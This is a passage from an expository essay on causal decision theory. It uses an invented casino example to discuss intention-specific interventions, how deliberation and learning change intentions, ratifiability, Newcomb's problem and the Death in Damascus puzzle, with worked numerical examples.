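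Park and Lee give a less convincing numerical example, which shows a large gain over changing one variable, W, alone but no gain over the best ordinary intervention. W affects the outcome both directly and through a chain of two other variables. Park and Lee report that the best ordinary setting of W succeeds 24 per cent of the time, and that sending one value of W to the outcome and another to the chain succeeds 88 per cent of the time, although their equations give about 82 per cent for the latter. An ordinary intervention that sets both W and the last variable in the chain also succeeds 82 per cent of the time.

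More options also take longer to try. Much of the paper is about using the causal diagram to remove options before learning starts, either because they always have the same average outcome as another option or because they can never be better than another. Two options are equivalent, for instance, if they differ only in where along a single path they introduce the same value. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee corrected some of the graphical results, algorithms and proofs, and recomputed or replaced the experiments. They also require the analyst to state which of these split interventions are physically possible.

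## When deliberation changes the intended action

So far, each gambler has had a single intention, and the only difficulty was recording it. But people often change their minds while choosing. A gambler may lean towards M1 when he first sees the machines, turn to M2 after some thought, and go back to M1 just before he sits down. "Given what he intends" could refer to any of these inclinations, so the agent's question is ambiguous until somebody specifies the moment.

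Let I_1 be the first inclination and I_n the final intention, the one the agent holds when deliberation ends. Each step between them can depend on the circumstances and on the earlier steps:

I_1 = g_1(U)

I_2 = g_2(I_1, U)

and so on, up to

I_n = g_n(I_1, …, I_{n−1}, U).

An agent left alone executes I_n, so the decision mechanism f_X is the whole chain from U to I_n. The casino's equation, D XOR B, gives only the final intention. Gamblers could reach it in one step or in ten, and the floor records and the results of the inspectors' trial would be the same.

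Doing the opposite of what one intends can be good or bad advice, depending on when the intention is recorded. Suppose that every gambler is first drawn to the machine that pays better for him, then settles on the other after deliberating. His final intention is still D XOR B, and reversing it still wins 45 per cent of the time. But if he reverses his first inclination instead, he plays the worse machine and wins 15 per cent of the time.

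### Why the final intention defines the natural choice

In the 2026 *Introduction*, Bareinboim and colleagues draw the decision mechanism as a diagram running from the agent's circumstances to a natural choice, with several stages at which the agent reconsiders. They say only the final choice matters. In their view, it represents what the agent naturally prefers and defines the agent's individuality, regardless of the path that led to it.

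The remark about individuality is not much of an argument. Someone who always feels drawn to blinking machines and always resists is no less an individual for having felt the pull. A better reason is that agents left alone act on their final intentions. The original question was about people for whom X = i, meaning people who would do *i* if nothing interfered, and these are exactly the people for whom I_n = i. It follows that

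E[Y_i | I_n = i] = E[Y | X = i],

so the final intention connects the experiment to records of what people do when nobody stops them. No earlier inclination has this connection, except by luck or when the agent never changes its mind.

Several of the methods described earlier depend on this equation. It lets a learner start with the casino's floor records, lets a gambler calculate the 0.45 by algebra when there are only two machines, and underlies the check against uninterrupted agents. The gambler who is first drawn to the better machine can correctly calculate, from the floor records and the trial, that people who would play M1 if left alone would win 45 per cent of the time on M2. If he applies that figure to his first inclination towards M1, he will switch to M2 and win a third as often as he expected.

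An early inclination comes before the action and can differ from it, so researchers can treat it like a patient's age. An ordinary randomised trial that records each person's first inclination at the start can estimate E[Y_x | I_1 = i], just as it can estimate how well a drug works in people over sixty. This is a simpler kind of question, in the middle layer of Pearl's hierarchy. The final intention is different because, in the original model, it is the same variable as the undisturbed action.

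### When the first inclination is less informative

The natural choice should therefore be defined by the final intention. However, the final intention is the best one to record in only one of two invented variants of the casino example.

The 2026 version of the casino story includes a reason for the gamblers' habits. M1 is the machine where a gambler has stopped, and M2 is the one next to it. Sober gamblers are shy, so they stay at a machine with steady lights and leave one that blinks. Drunk gamblers like attention and do the reverse.

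In the first variant, the shyness acts immediately and the drink acts a moment later. Everybody first leans towards M1 if the lights are steady and M2 if they blink, so the first inclination is B. Sober gamblers stick to it and drunk gamblers switch, so the final intention is still D XOR B.

| Gambler | Lights | First inclination | Final intention | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
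|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | M1 | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Steady | M1 | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M2 | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who first lean towards M1 are those facing steady lights. They win at a rate of (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25 on M1 and (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35 on M2. These rates are reversed for gamblers who first lean towards M2. The best policy therefore wins 35 per cent of the time with a record of the first inclination, compared with 30 per cent with no record and 45 per cent with a record of the final intention.

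In this variant, it is better to wait, because the first inclination contains information about the lights but none about the drink. The final intention combines information about both in exactly the way that matters for the odds.

The floor records also no longer give the win rate for following a first inclination. People who follow their first inclination win 25 per cent of the time, but people on the floor win 15 per cent, because half of them have changed their minds by the time they play. A gambler who did the algebra and applied the result to his first inclination would expect to win 45 per cent of the time by switching, but would actually win 35 per cent of the time.

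The first inclination can be treated as a record of the final intention that is wrong 50 per cent of the time. If those errors were random, the record would be useless. It still has some use because only drunk gamblers change their minds, and drink affects the odds.

### When the first inclination is more informative

In the second variant, the gamblers' first inclination is still D XOR B, as in the original. But they have all heard that leaving a machine is unlucky, so after a little thought they all stay and play M1. The payout table is unchanged.

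Recording the final intention is now useless, because the superstition makes it M1 for everybody. Sorting gamblers by it puts them all in one group, who win 30 per cent of the time on either machine. The first inclination is still a good measure of a gambler's circumstances. Recording it splits the gamblers into the same two groups as in the original casino, and those who reverse it win 45 per cent of the time.

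The ordinary data would not reveal this. People on the floor and the inspectors' recruits both win 30 per cent of the time on M1. The rates agree because the executed action no longer depends on drink or lights, so the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in such a case an agent's intended action adds nothing and a learner can ignore it. That is correct for the final intention, but their result doesn't cover an inclination the agent had and then dropped.

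Something similar could happen in a hospital with a strict guideline. A doctor might feel uneasy about giving drug A to a particular patient but prescribe it anyway, because the guideline requires starting with A. Her prescriptions would be the same for everyone, so they would contain no information about the patients. A record of her unease could help to choose the drug if the unease responds to something real that is missing from the file, but would be useless otherwise. Only a trial that recorded her unease could distinguish the two cases.

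Only the final choice matters for defining what the agent would naturally do, but in the second variant, recording only that choice is not enough. Thinking longer can add information to an intention or remove it, and nobody can tell which from the final intentions alone.

### Keeping the whole series

An experimenter who is unsure which moment to record could record all of them. Let h be a complete series, such as "M1, then M2, then M1". A policy can then choose the action x that maximises E[Y_x | h], and on average it gets

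Σ_h P(h) · max_x E[Y_x | h].

The best result from the whole series is never less than the best result from the final intention alone, or from any other single entry, because someone who has the whole series can ignore the other entries. The whole series gives no improvement over the final intention exactly when, for each final intention that occurs, one action is best whatever path led to that intention.

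The whole series of intentions can also be more informative than any single one. Suppose the gamblers from the first variant, who start with B and end with D XOR B, face new odds that depend only on drink. M1 pays out 50 per cent of the time to sober gamblers and 10 per cent to drunk ones, and M2 does the reverse. The first inclination doesn't help, because it depends only on the lights, which no longer affect the odds. The final intention doesn't help either, because half the gamblers heading for each machine are drunk. But the gamblers who changed their minds are exactly the drunk ones, so sending them to M2 and everyone else to M1 wins 50 per cent of the time.

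| Invented casino | No record | First inclination | Final intention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shyness first, drink later | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Original pull, then everyone stays at M1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Shyness first, drink later, odds depend on drink only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the television experiment described earlier, viewers who made the same final choice gave different average ratings depending on what they had named beforehand. This suggests that the path to a choice can matter outside invented examples. To tell whether those viewers should have watched different programmes, we would also need to know how each group would have rated the alternatives.

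To estimate the averages, the experimenter records the series and then tosses the coin. The proof from the single-intention case still works with *h* in place of *i*, because the coin depends on nothing except possibly the record. But recording an early inclination must also not affect the later ones, and asking a gambler which way he is leaning could easily change them. Watching his eyes or his path across the floor interferes less but is less reliable.

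The larger obstacle is the amount of data needed. With K actions and n recorded steps, there can be K^n different series. Each series needs a cell for every executed action, so there can be K^(n+1) cells. If 400 gamblers choose between two machines and the series are equally common, each cell holds about 100 people when the experimenter records one step, 50 with two, and 6 with five. With 6 people per cell, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish 0.15 from 0.45 with any confidence.

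A learning algorithm has the same difficulty. Bareinboim and colleagues derive a limit on regret for an algorithm that runs a separate copy of UCB for each intention. Their derivation also works with a separate copy for each series, but the limit then grows by a factor of √K with every extra step recorded, which means it doubles each time if there are four machines. These are worst-case limits, and many of the possible series may never occur.

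Floor records are also less useful here. The 0.15 for M1 is now an average over everyone who played it, whatever they first intended. In the first variant, it combines sober gamblers who stuck with M1 and win 10 per cent of the time with drunk gamblers who switched to M1 and win 20 per cent. A learner can use the 0.15 to check those two estimates against each other, but can't get either one from it alone.

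Recording a summary of the series is often a sensible compromise. In the third casino, the experimenter only needs to record whether the gambler changed his mind, which takes four cells instead of eight. But the experimenter has to guess which summary matters, and a wrong guess can lose as much as recording the wrong moment.

### When the agent learns from the answers

So far, the experiment has not affected the agent's deliberation. A different problem arises when the agent learns the results and they change what it intends.

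Suppose a gambler has learned from the inspectors' notebook that he should reverse his intention. At first he notices the pull towards M1, remembers the rule and plays M2. After enough evenings he may no longer notice the pull and just walk to the better machine. His decision mechanism used to be D XOR B and is now the opposite. If he still applies the rule, he reverses his intention a second time and plays the machine that the casino wanted him to play, so his win rate falls from 45 to 15 per cent.

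The rule fails because E[Y_x | I = i] depends on the decision mechanism, although the notation doesn't show it. It is an average of f_Y(x, u) over the circumstances in which f_X(u) = i. Learning leaves the payouts f_Y and the distribution of circumstances P(U) alone, but it changes f_X and therefore changes which circumstances go with each intention. The gamblers who now head for M1 are those who used to head for M2, so the two rows of the casino's table swap places:

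| Intended machine, after learning | Chance of winning if executed action is M1 | Chance of winning if executed action is M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| M2 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Bareinboim and colleagues assume this does not happen. Their proof that the averages stay the same from one decision to the next requires f_X to stay the same too, as it does in their simulations. Their theorem that using the intention is never worse than ignoring it also takes the decision mechanism as given. A gambler who keeps following the reversing rule after his intentions have changed does worse than one who tosses a coin.

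If only some gamblers have learned the rule, the record loses value gradually as their share, r, rises to one half. Suppose that learning is unrelated to drink or lights. Gamblers who intend to play M1 then win at a rate of 0.15 + 0.30r on M1 and 0.45 − 0.30r on M2. These are the same formulas as for random recording errors, with r in place of the error rate. When half the gamblers have learned, the machines look identical again, and the best policy based on the intention wins only 30 per cent of the time. Beyond one half, the best such policy is to follow the intention, and its win rate rises to 45 per cent when everyone has learned. If the notebook also recorded whether each gambler knows the rule, a 45 per cent win rate would be possible for any r.

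### Why the new intention should be followed

A gambler who has fully learned the lesson should stop reversing, and the same holds for agents in general. Let g(i) be the best action for people with the old intention *i*, and suppose the agent's new intention is exactly g(i). People whose new intention is j may have had different old intentions, but for each of those, j was at least as good as any other action, so it is at least as good on average for the whole group. An agent that uses only its new intention to choose can therefore do no better than to act on that intention, and its average outcome is the same as under the old rule.

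The argument also identifies the wrong step in a puzzle from Pearl's *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret* (2010). Students are choosing between schools A and B, and according to the data, those who choose either school would have done better at the other. A student about to choose A reads the data and switches to B. He then counts himself among the students who choose B, finds that they would be better off at A, and switches back. He is wrong to count himself among them, because the data come from students who chose without seeing the data. His circumstances are still those of the students who were heading for A, so the figures for students who chose B on their own don't apply to him.

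The student can get this right only if he remembers which action he was inclined towards at first. If he knows only that he is now inclined towards B, and not whether the data influenced him, he can't choose the right row of the table.

### Separating the rule from the intention

The simplest remedy is to record the intention before the agent consults the rule. A doctor could name the drug she would prescribe before her computer displays a recommendation, which might otherwise influence her. She has to finish deliberating before she names it, or the record will contain an early inclination that may be worth less, as in the first variant.

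This works well on the first day, but less well after a year, when she can predict what the computer will recommend. How quickly the remedy loses its effect depends on where the intention comes from. If it is an unconscious pull, as in the casino, it may persist long after the gambler knows about it, just as an optical illusion looks the same after you measure the lines. If it comes from a belief about which drug is better, the belief is likely to change once she sees the results.

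Another remedy is to have one party form the intention and another carry out the action. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop arranged this way, although for a different purpose. Only the software needs the rule, so the manager could go on forming intentions as he always has.

In practice, he would probably notice the overrides, because he can see the shelves and the stock at each step depends on what the software did at the previous one. In the invented model, his intention responds to the current stock by the same equation at every step, so he sees the effects of the overrides but never learns from them. If he learned and began to intend what the software had been doing, software that kept reversing his intentions would earn 0.1 per step instead of 0.9. The published total of 9 for the best policy implies that each reward counts for a tenth less than the one before, so the total would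 fall to 1.

The separation is more secure when the person forming the intentions never finds out what was done or how it turned out, as with clinicians who read trial files. But these clinicians can't learn from their mistakes, so their judgement never improves. A hospital that also depends on them to treat patients would lose more than it gained.

The remaining option is to accept that intentions change and estimate the averages again. But a learner that simply adds new results to the old ones can get stuck. Suppose the notebook has 100 old lines for gamblers who intended M1 and played M2, with a win rate of 0.45, and 100 for those who intended M1 and played M1, with a win rate of 0.15. Then everyone's intentions flip. A learner that always picks the machine with the higher average keeps sending gamblers who intend M1 to M2, where they now win 15 per cent of the time. After 900 more plays,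 the pooled rate for M2 is (45 + 135) / 1,000 = 0.18, which is still higher than M1's 0.15. The rate for M2 approaches 0.15 from above, and M1 gets no new plays that could raise its own rate, so, apart from chance, the learner keeps choosing M2 even though M1 is now better for these gamblers.

The agent therefore has to keep trying the machine that looks worse and give old records less weight. Even if it splits new plays equally between the machines, it needs as many new records as old ones before the pooled averages become equal. Using only recent records is faster, but the smaller sample gives larger standard errors.

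If the inspectors left a random share of gamblers alone, that group's win rate would give them an early warning that the notebook was out of date, without their having to stop anyone. Gamblers left alone won 15 per cent of the time under the old mechanism, and they will win 45 per cent of the time once they have all learned to pick the better machine for themselves.

Unlike the other remedies, re-estimating doesn't require the agent to remain ignorant. It can also come to an end, because once the gambler has fully absorbed the old lesson, the new estimates favour what he already intends, so he has no reason to change again. For gamblers who visit the casino once, it is easier to record the intention before they see the rule. But it is hard to see how somebody who makes the same kind of decision every day and sees the results could avoid estimating again.

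### Interruptions that start more deliberation

When the oracle interrupts an agent, the agent deliberates again before acting and may choose differently. If a gambler was about to play M1 and settles on M2 after being stopped, M2 could seem to be his final intention. But the oracle would have to stop him again to record it, and he might then reconsider and change his mind again, so it is unclear whether any intention is the last one.

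The definition avoids this regress. The final intention is the one the gambler would have acted on without interference, so it is fixed before the oracle speaks. Any thinking that the interruption prompts is part of the policy π, which takes the intention and returns an executed action. Even if the gambler reconsiders repeatedly after being stopped, the first column of the notebook will still contain M1.

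This also answers a possible objection that the procedure forces people to decide too early. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce criticises examples that make agents commit before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. Recording an intention gives the gambler more information without committing him, and he can use that information before he makes a binding choice.

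Finding the right moment to interrupt is harder than defining it. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff (2013) model how software agents form intentions, which they treat as plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. They describe deliberation as continuous. The world changes while the agent is thinking, so it has to balance commitment against reconsideration. On this account, a commitment makes a change of mind less likely but can't rule one out, so deliberation ends only when the agent acts.

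Their main example also shows that a settled intention need not specify a single action. Phil is a politician who is certain to keep his seat in the House of Representatives but could stand for the Senate instead. He values a House seat at 200, a Senate seat at 300 and a lost Senate race at 100, so standing for the Senate is worthwhile if his chance of winning is above one half. He can commission an opinion poll first, and he thinks there is a 42 per cent chance that it will favour the switch. He might therefore be fully committed to standing for the Senate if the poll favours it and for the House if it doesn't. An interviewer who asked him today which race he intends to enter, and wrote down "House" because it is more likely, would be recording a guess. The interviewer has to wait for the poll to learn the intended action.

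Agents who expect to be interrupted cause a further problem. If the oracle stops every gambler, regulars will learn that their first answer never counts, and they may put off thinking until they are asked. What they were "about to do" is then a placeholder, and it may not depend on drink or lights in the way their real choices did. The obvious precaution is to interrupt rarely and unpredictably. If the oracle stops one gambler in ten, gamblers have a good reason to choose properly before reaching the machine, because they will probably have to act on that choice. However, filling 400 lines in the notebook then requires about 4,000 gamblers.

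An agent who interrupts himself can't take that precaution. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a gambler who watches himself decide and intercepts the decision just before he pulls the lever. On the first evening, the intercepted choice is his natural one. If he does this every evening, checking his impulse becomes part of how he decides, and what he would do "if nothing interfered" could mean what he would do without the check or what he would do after it. His circumstances determine both choices, and he can use either as long as his figures come from the same stage of the decision. The floor records of other gamblers cover only people who don't check.

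In the worst case, a gambler might never stop checking, because, like Pearl's student, he applies the old table to each new inclination and reverses it every time. He then has no final intention, so f_X(u), which must have a value for every u, is undefined. In reality the casino eventually closes, and he plays whichever machine he favours then. His chance of winning is 0.45 if he has reversed his original inclination an odd number of times and 0.15 if he has reversed it an even number of times. If both are equally likely and the closing time is unrelated to drink or lights, he wins 30 per cent of the time, as he would by tossing a coin at the start. He could stop sooner if he reached a ratifiable action, one that still looked at least as good as the alternative on the supposition that he had finally decided on it.

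## Whether a decision still looks best once it is made

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, to repair his own account of rational choice, evidential decision theory. On that theory, an agent should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Newcomb's problem shows why the theory needed repair. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent box holds $1,000. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

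If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already there or not and the second box adds $1,000 either way. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) notes that many philosophers think the causal answer is correct.

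Evidential decision theory ranks actions by E[Y | X = x], the average of Y among people who do x. Causal decision theory, in its simplest form, ranks them by E[Y_x]. Ratifiability uses a third average, which depends on both the intended action and the executed one.

### Deciding on an act and performing it

Jeffrey proposed that an agent should judge an act after finally deciding on it but before performing it. According to Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, the resulting maxim is that agents should make decisions they can ratify once they have made them. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take one box should think that the million is probably there, and would therefore expect $991,000 from taking both boxes but $990,000 from taking one. Someone who has decided to take both expects $11,000, and would expect only $10,000 from taking one. Taking both is therefore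 the only ratifiable decision.

Jeffrey's definition was informal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made it precise. Let K stand for the states of the world that the agent can't influence and that, together with the action, determine the payoff V. The expected payoff of x, on the supposition that the agent does *i*, is

U(x | i) = Σ_K P(K | i) · V(x, K),

and *i* is ratifiable if U(i | i) ≥ U(x | i) for every available x.

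This has the same form as a comparison of intention-specific effects. The circumstances u take the place of K, and f_Y takes the place of V. Suppose that the agent's beliefs about its circumstances, given a decision to do *i*, match the actual proportions among agents who intended *i*. Then U(x | i) equals E[Y_x | I = i], and *i* is ratifiable exactly when

E[Y_i | I = i] ≥ E[Y_x | I = i] for every x.

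A trial that records intentions measures every quantity in this condition, although Jeffrey and Skyrms were not writing about such trials. Neither machine in the casino satisfies the condition, because a gambler who intends to play either one would win 15 per cent of the time on that machine and 45 per cent of the time on the other.

In Jeffrey's version the agent supposes a final decision, while in Skyrms's he supposes the act itself. The two can differ if the agent might not carry out the decision. Skyrms mentions an example that Jeffrey credits to Bas van Fraassen, in which a prisoner and his clone must each decide whether to betray the other. If the prisoner is not quite certain to do what he has decided, then even after he supposes a decision, what he finally does can still be evidence about what the clone does.

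In the inspectors' trial, a coin toss determines which machine the gambler plays. Once we know which machine the gambler intended to play, we therefore learn nothing more about the gambler's circumstances from the machine actually played. The trial thus carries out the separation of deciding from performing that Jeffrey asked the agent to imagine.

### What an agent learns from its own inclination

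Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in another way in 1982. Khan explains his argument with a fictional gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the gene. Eells replied that the gene can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If T is a full description of these and C is the presence of the gene, then

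P(smokes | T, C) = P(smokes | T, not C).

The agent's liking for cigarettes, T, is evidence of the gene, but the agent has that evidence before choosing whether to smoke. If the gene makes no difference to the probability of smoking once T is known, then smoking is no further evidence about the gene, because probabilistic independence is symmetrical. Evidential decision theory can then recommend smoking, as causal decision theory does. Philosophers call T a "metatickle", after an imaginary case in which a tickle in the agent's little finger reveals what the predictor has done.

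In the casino, the gambler's intention can serve as T. Before he notices that he is heading for M1, he has only the floor figures, which are 0.15 for both machines. Once he notices, he can use his inclination as evidence, and the relevant figures become 0.15 for M1 and 0.45 for M2. If he then decides to play M2 because of those figures, the decision gives him no further evidence about the lights or his drinking, and evidential and causal decision theory both recommend M2.

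It has also made M2 ratifiable. Suppose he remembers that he was heading for M1 and imagines that he has finally decided on M2. His circumstances are still those of people who were heading for M1, so he should still expect to win 45 per cent of the time on M2 and 15 per cent on M1, and M2 still looks best. A gambler who knows only which machine he has ended up favouring, and who applies the floor figures to himself, has no ratifiable choice.

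Eells's argument requires the agent to know its beliefs and desires, and the hidden cause to affect the action only through them. He thought it safe to assume, for instance, that the cause doesn't change the agent's rule for making decisions. According to Khan, Simon Huttegger finds that neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained how an agent acquires such complete self-knowledge. Huttegger also grants that a predictor might know more about how an agent decides than the agent does. In that case the action remains evidence about the prediction, however carefully the agent has examined itself.

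### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) uses an old story to show how a decision can stop looking best once it is made. In the story, which philosophers call *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because the appointment was in Aleppo.

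Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in at the appointed time. If the man decides to stay in Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book names Damascus, so he would rather be in Aleppo. If he decides to go to Aleppo, he would rather stay in Damascus for the same reason.

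Khan gives the traveller a payoff of 10 for surviving and subtracts 1 for the journey to Aleppo. If the book is right 90 per cent of the time, these are the expected payoffs:

| Supposed decision | Payoff from staying | Payoff from fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 8 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | 0 |

Neither decision is ratifiable. Evidential decision theory compares only the 1 in the top left with the 0 in the bottom right, so it recommends staying, which saves the cost of the journey. Causal decision theory's recommendation is unstable, because it depends on where the traveller thinks Death will be, and that depends on where he thinks he will go himself. Gibbard and Harper accept this instability as correct.

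### Deliberation as a search for equilibrium

Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that an agent's deliberation can change course even when the only new information comes from the deliberation itself. In Skyrms's model of this process, the agent assigns probabilities to its possible actions, calculates which action looks better, shifts some probability towards it, and calculates again.

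Let p be the traveller's probability that he will end up fleeing. With a book that is right 90 per cent of the time, his probability that Death will be in Aleppo is

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Staying then has an expected payoff of 10q, and fleeing has an expected payoff of 9 − 10q. Khan describes several rules for shifting probability. One of them starts with the status quo, which is the average of the two payoffs weighted by their current probabilities. An action's advantage is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. In discrete steps, the rule is

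new p = (k·p + advantage of fleeing) / (k + sum of both advantages),

where a larger k means a more cautious deliberator.

Suppose that k is 10 and the traveller begins with a strong leaning towards staying, so p = 0.2. His probability that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.26, which makes staying worth 2.6 and fleeing worth 6.4. The status quo is 0.8(2.6) + 0.2(6.4) = 3.36, so fleeing has an advantage of 3.04 and staying has none. The new probability of fleeing is

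(2 + 3.04) / (10 + 3.04) = 0.387.

Having moved towards fleeing, he must now take Death's presence in Aleppo to be more likely.

| Update | Probability of fleeing | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Payoff from staying | Payoff from fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.260 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| After one | 0.387 | 0.409 | 4.09 | 4.91 |
| After two | 0.416 | 0.433 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Equilibrium | 0.4375 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

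At 0.4375 both cities look equally good, so he has no reason to shift further. (Khan gives the equilibrium for a 99 per cent reliable book as 0.474, but the same payoffs give 0.449.)

A traveller who adjusts in larger steps may never settle. With k = 1 instead of 10, the first update takes him from 0.20 to 0.80 and the second takes him back to 0.14. He ends up swinging between about 0.13 and 0.83 for as long as he deliberates, like the student in Pearl's puzzle, who changes schools every time he rereads the data. Whether deliberation settles therefore depends on the size of its steps as well as on the decision.

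Philosophers disagree about what a traveller at equilibrium should do. Skyrms's traveller can choose only a city, so equilibrium leaves him undecided. Joyce thinks the traveller has used all his information once he reaches equilibrium, and may then choose either city because both look equally good. Joyce made his complaint about examples that force an early commitment in reply to Andy Egan, who had constructed cases in which causal decision theory seems to recommend an action that the agent can foresee regretting.

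In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) begins from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He compares a person's future self to a friend who shares all their values but knows more. A person should take such a friend's advice, and so should also defer to what they expect to want once they know more.

He first uses the maxim to argue against evidential decision theory. Mary faces a Newcomb problem with $10 and $1 in place of the million and the thousand, and a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. If she follows evidential decision theory, she values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2. She types in her choice. Before anyone carries it out, she sees what the boxes contain but is no longer certain what she typed. Whatever she sees, she will then value taking both boxes at $1 more than taking one. She can therefore foresee that she will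 disagree with her earlier ranking.

Mary's boxes cause no such trouble for standard causal decision theory, but Arntzenius thinks unstable cases like the traveller's are a real problem for it. In his own theory, the agent deliberates to an equilibrium and ends with a "mixed" decision that gives each action a probability. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected payoffs, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

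The traveller has a more practical reason for doubt. At equilibrium he thinks he has a 45 per cent chance of surviving if he stays and a 55 per cent chance if he flees. But if the book is right 90 per cent of the time about where people like him end up, only 10 per cent of them survive, whichever city they choose. The equilibrium figures are correct only until he settles on a city and so knows where he will go.

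Tossing a fair coin to decide would save him half the time, provided that Death can't predict the result. Skyrms discusses randomising against a similar predictor, the Mean Demon. A random device that costs nothing and can't be predicted would give the agent a ratifiable act, but the device might cost too much, and the demon might be able to predict that the agent will randomise, or even the outcome. An agent therefore can't assume that a ratifiable act is available.

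Huttegger instead models deliberation as a process in which the correlation itself weakens as the agent gets to know its own beliefs and desires. The probabilities that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller flees and if he stays gradually move closer together. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential deliberator of this kind always ends up taking both boxes, which is what Eells wanted to show.

Khan proves that the same model doesn't reconcile the two theories in the Damascus case. With the payoffs above, staying and fleeing look equally good whenever the two conditional probabilities add up to 0.9. If the probabilities approach each other at the same speed, their sum stays constant. A traveller who starts with 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1, therefore becomes certain to stay, while one who starts with a sum below 0.9 becomes certain to flee. The traveller would end at the causal theorist's mixture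 only with an unlikely combination of speeds and starting points.

### Why the casino's experiment doesn't work on Death

Suppose researchers run the casino inspectors' trial on travellers in Damascus. They wait until a traveller has finished deliberating, record the city where he intends to be tomorrow, toss a coin to choose a city, and take him there. In 90 per cent of cases, Death's appointment book lists the city the traveller decided on, but Death can't predict the coin.

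| Intended city | Chance of surviving if the coin picks Damascus | Chance of surviving if the coin picks Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Aleppo | 0.90 | 0.10 |

This looks like the casino's table with a larger contrast, and it passes all the usual checks. Travellers left to follow their own intentions survive 10 per cent of the time, as do those whom the coin sends to the city they intended. Averaged over intentions, the survival rate is 50 per cent in each city, the same result an ordinary trial would give.

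A traveller who intends to stay in Damascus reads these results and sees that people like him survive 90 per cent of the time in Aleppo. He adopts the rule of switching and goes there. His chance of surviving is 10 per cent, because Death predicted where his deliberation would end, and that deliberation included reading the results and adopting the rule.

The trial was sound, and it measured E[Y_Aleppo | I = Damascus], the chance that a traveller who intends to go to Damascus survives when something outside his deliberation sends him to Aleppo. The traveller wanted to know what would happen if he chose to go to Aleppo himself.

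In the equations, the altered model assumes that Y = f_Y(X, U), whatever policy π picks the executed action. This holds when π is a coin that Death can't foresee. If the traveller adopts π himself, it becomes one of the things that Death predicts, so the outcome equation should read

Y = f_Y(X, U, π).

All the data come from a single value of π, the coin, so they cannot show what happens when π changes. A larger trial of the same design would estimate the 0.90 more precisely, but the traveller still could not learn from it what his own switch would do.

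The gambler can use his results because the odds on each machine depend only on whether he is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. If a drunk gambler facing blinking lights is heading for M1 and turns to M2 instead, neither condition changes, so M2 still pays out 40 per cent of the time. But if the casino replaced its sensors with a program that correctly predicted which machine each gambler would play after consulting the notebook, and set that machine to pay out 15 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent, reversing would gain him nothing.

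In double reversal, a gambler in the casino applies the rule to an intention that already reflects it, so it helps to record his intention before he sees the rule. This precaution doesn't prevent the failure in Damascus, where the traveller reverses only once and the researchers may have recorded his original intention perfectly.

Ratifiability doesn't distinguish the gambler's case from the traveller's if we apply it only to the intentions in the trial, because both machines and both cities fail. The cases differ when the agent supposes that it has finally decided to switch. If the gambler remembers where he was heading, the odds stay the same and his new choice passes. The traveller's new choice still fails, because Death is then likely to be in the city he has switched to.

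Between these extremes, Death might foresee only some switches. Let s be the share of switching travellers whose switch Death takes into account, with the book otherwise naming the city they first intended. Their chance of surviving is

0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.9 − 0.8s.

If Death compiled the book from the habits of people who had never heard of the rule, s might be close to zero, and switching would work almost as well as the trial suggests. Switching beats tossing an unpredictable coin as long as s is below one half, but at s = 1 it is no better than following the original intention. The trial can't estimate s, because none of its subjects switched deliberately. To estimate it, researchers would have to randomly assign some travellers the rule of switching instead of a city, early enough for Death to take the rule into account when compiling the book.

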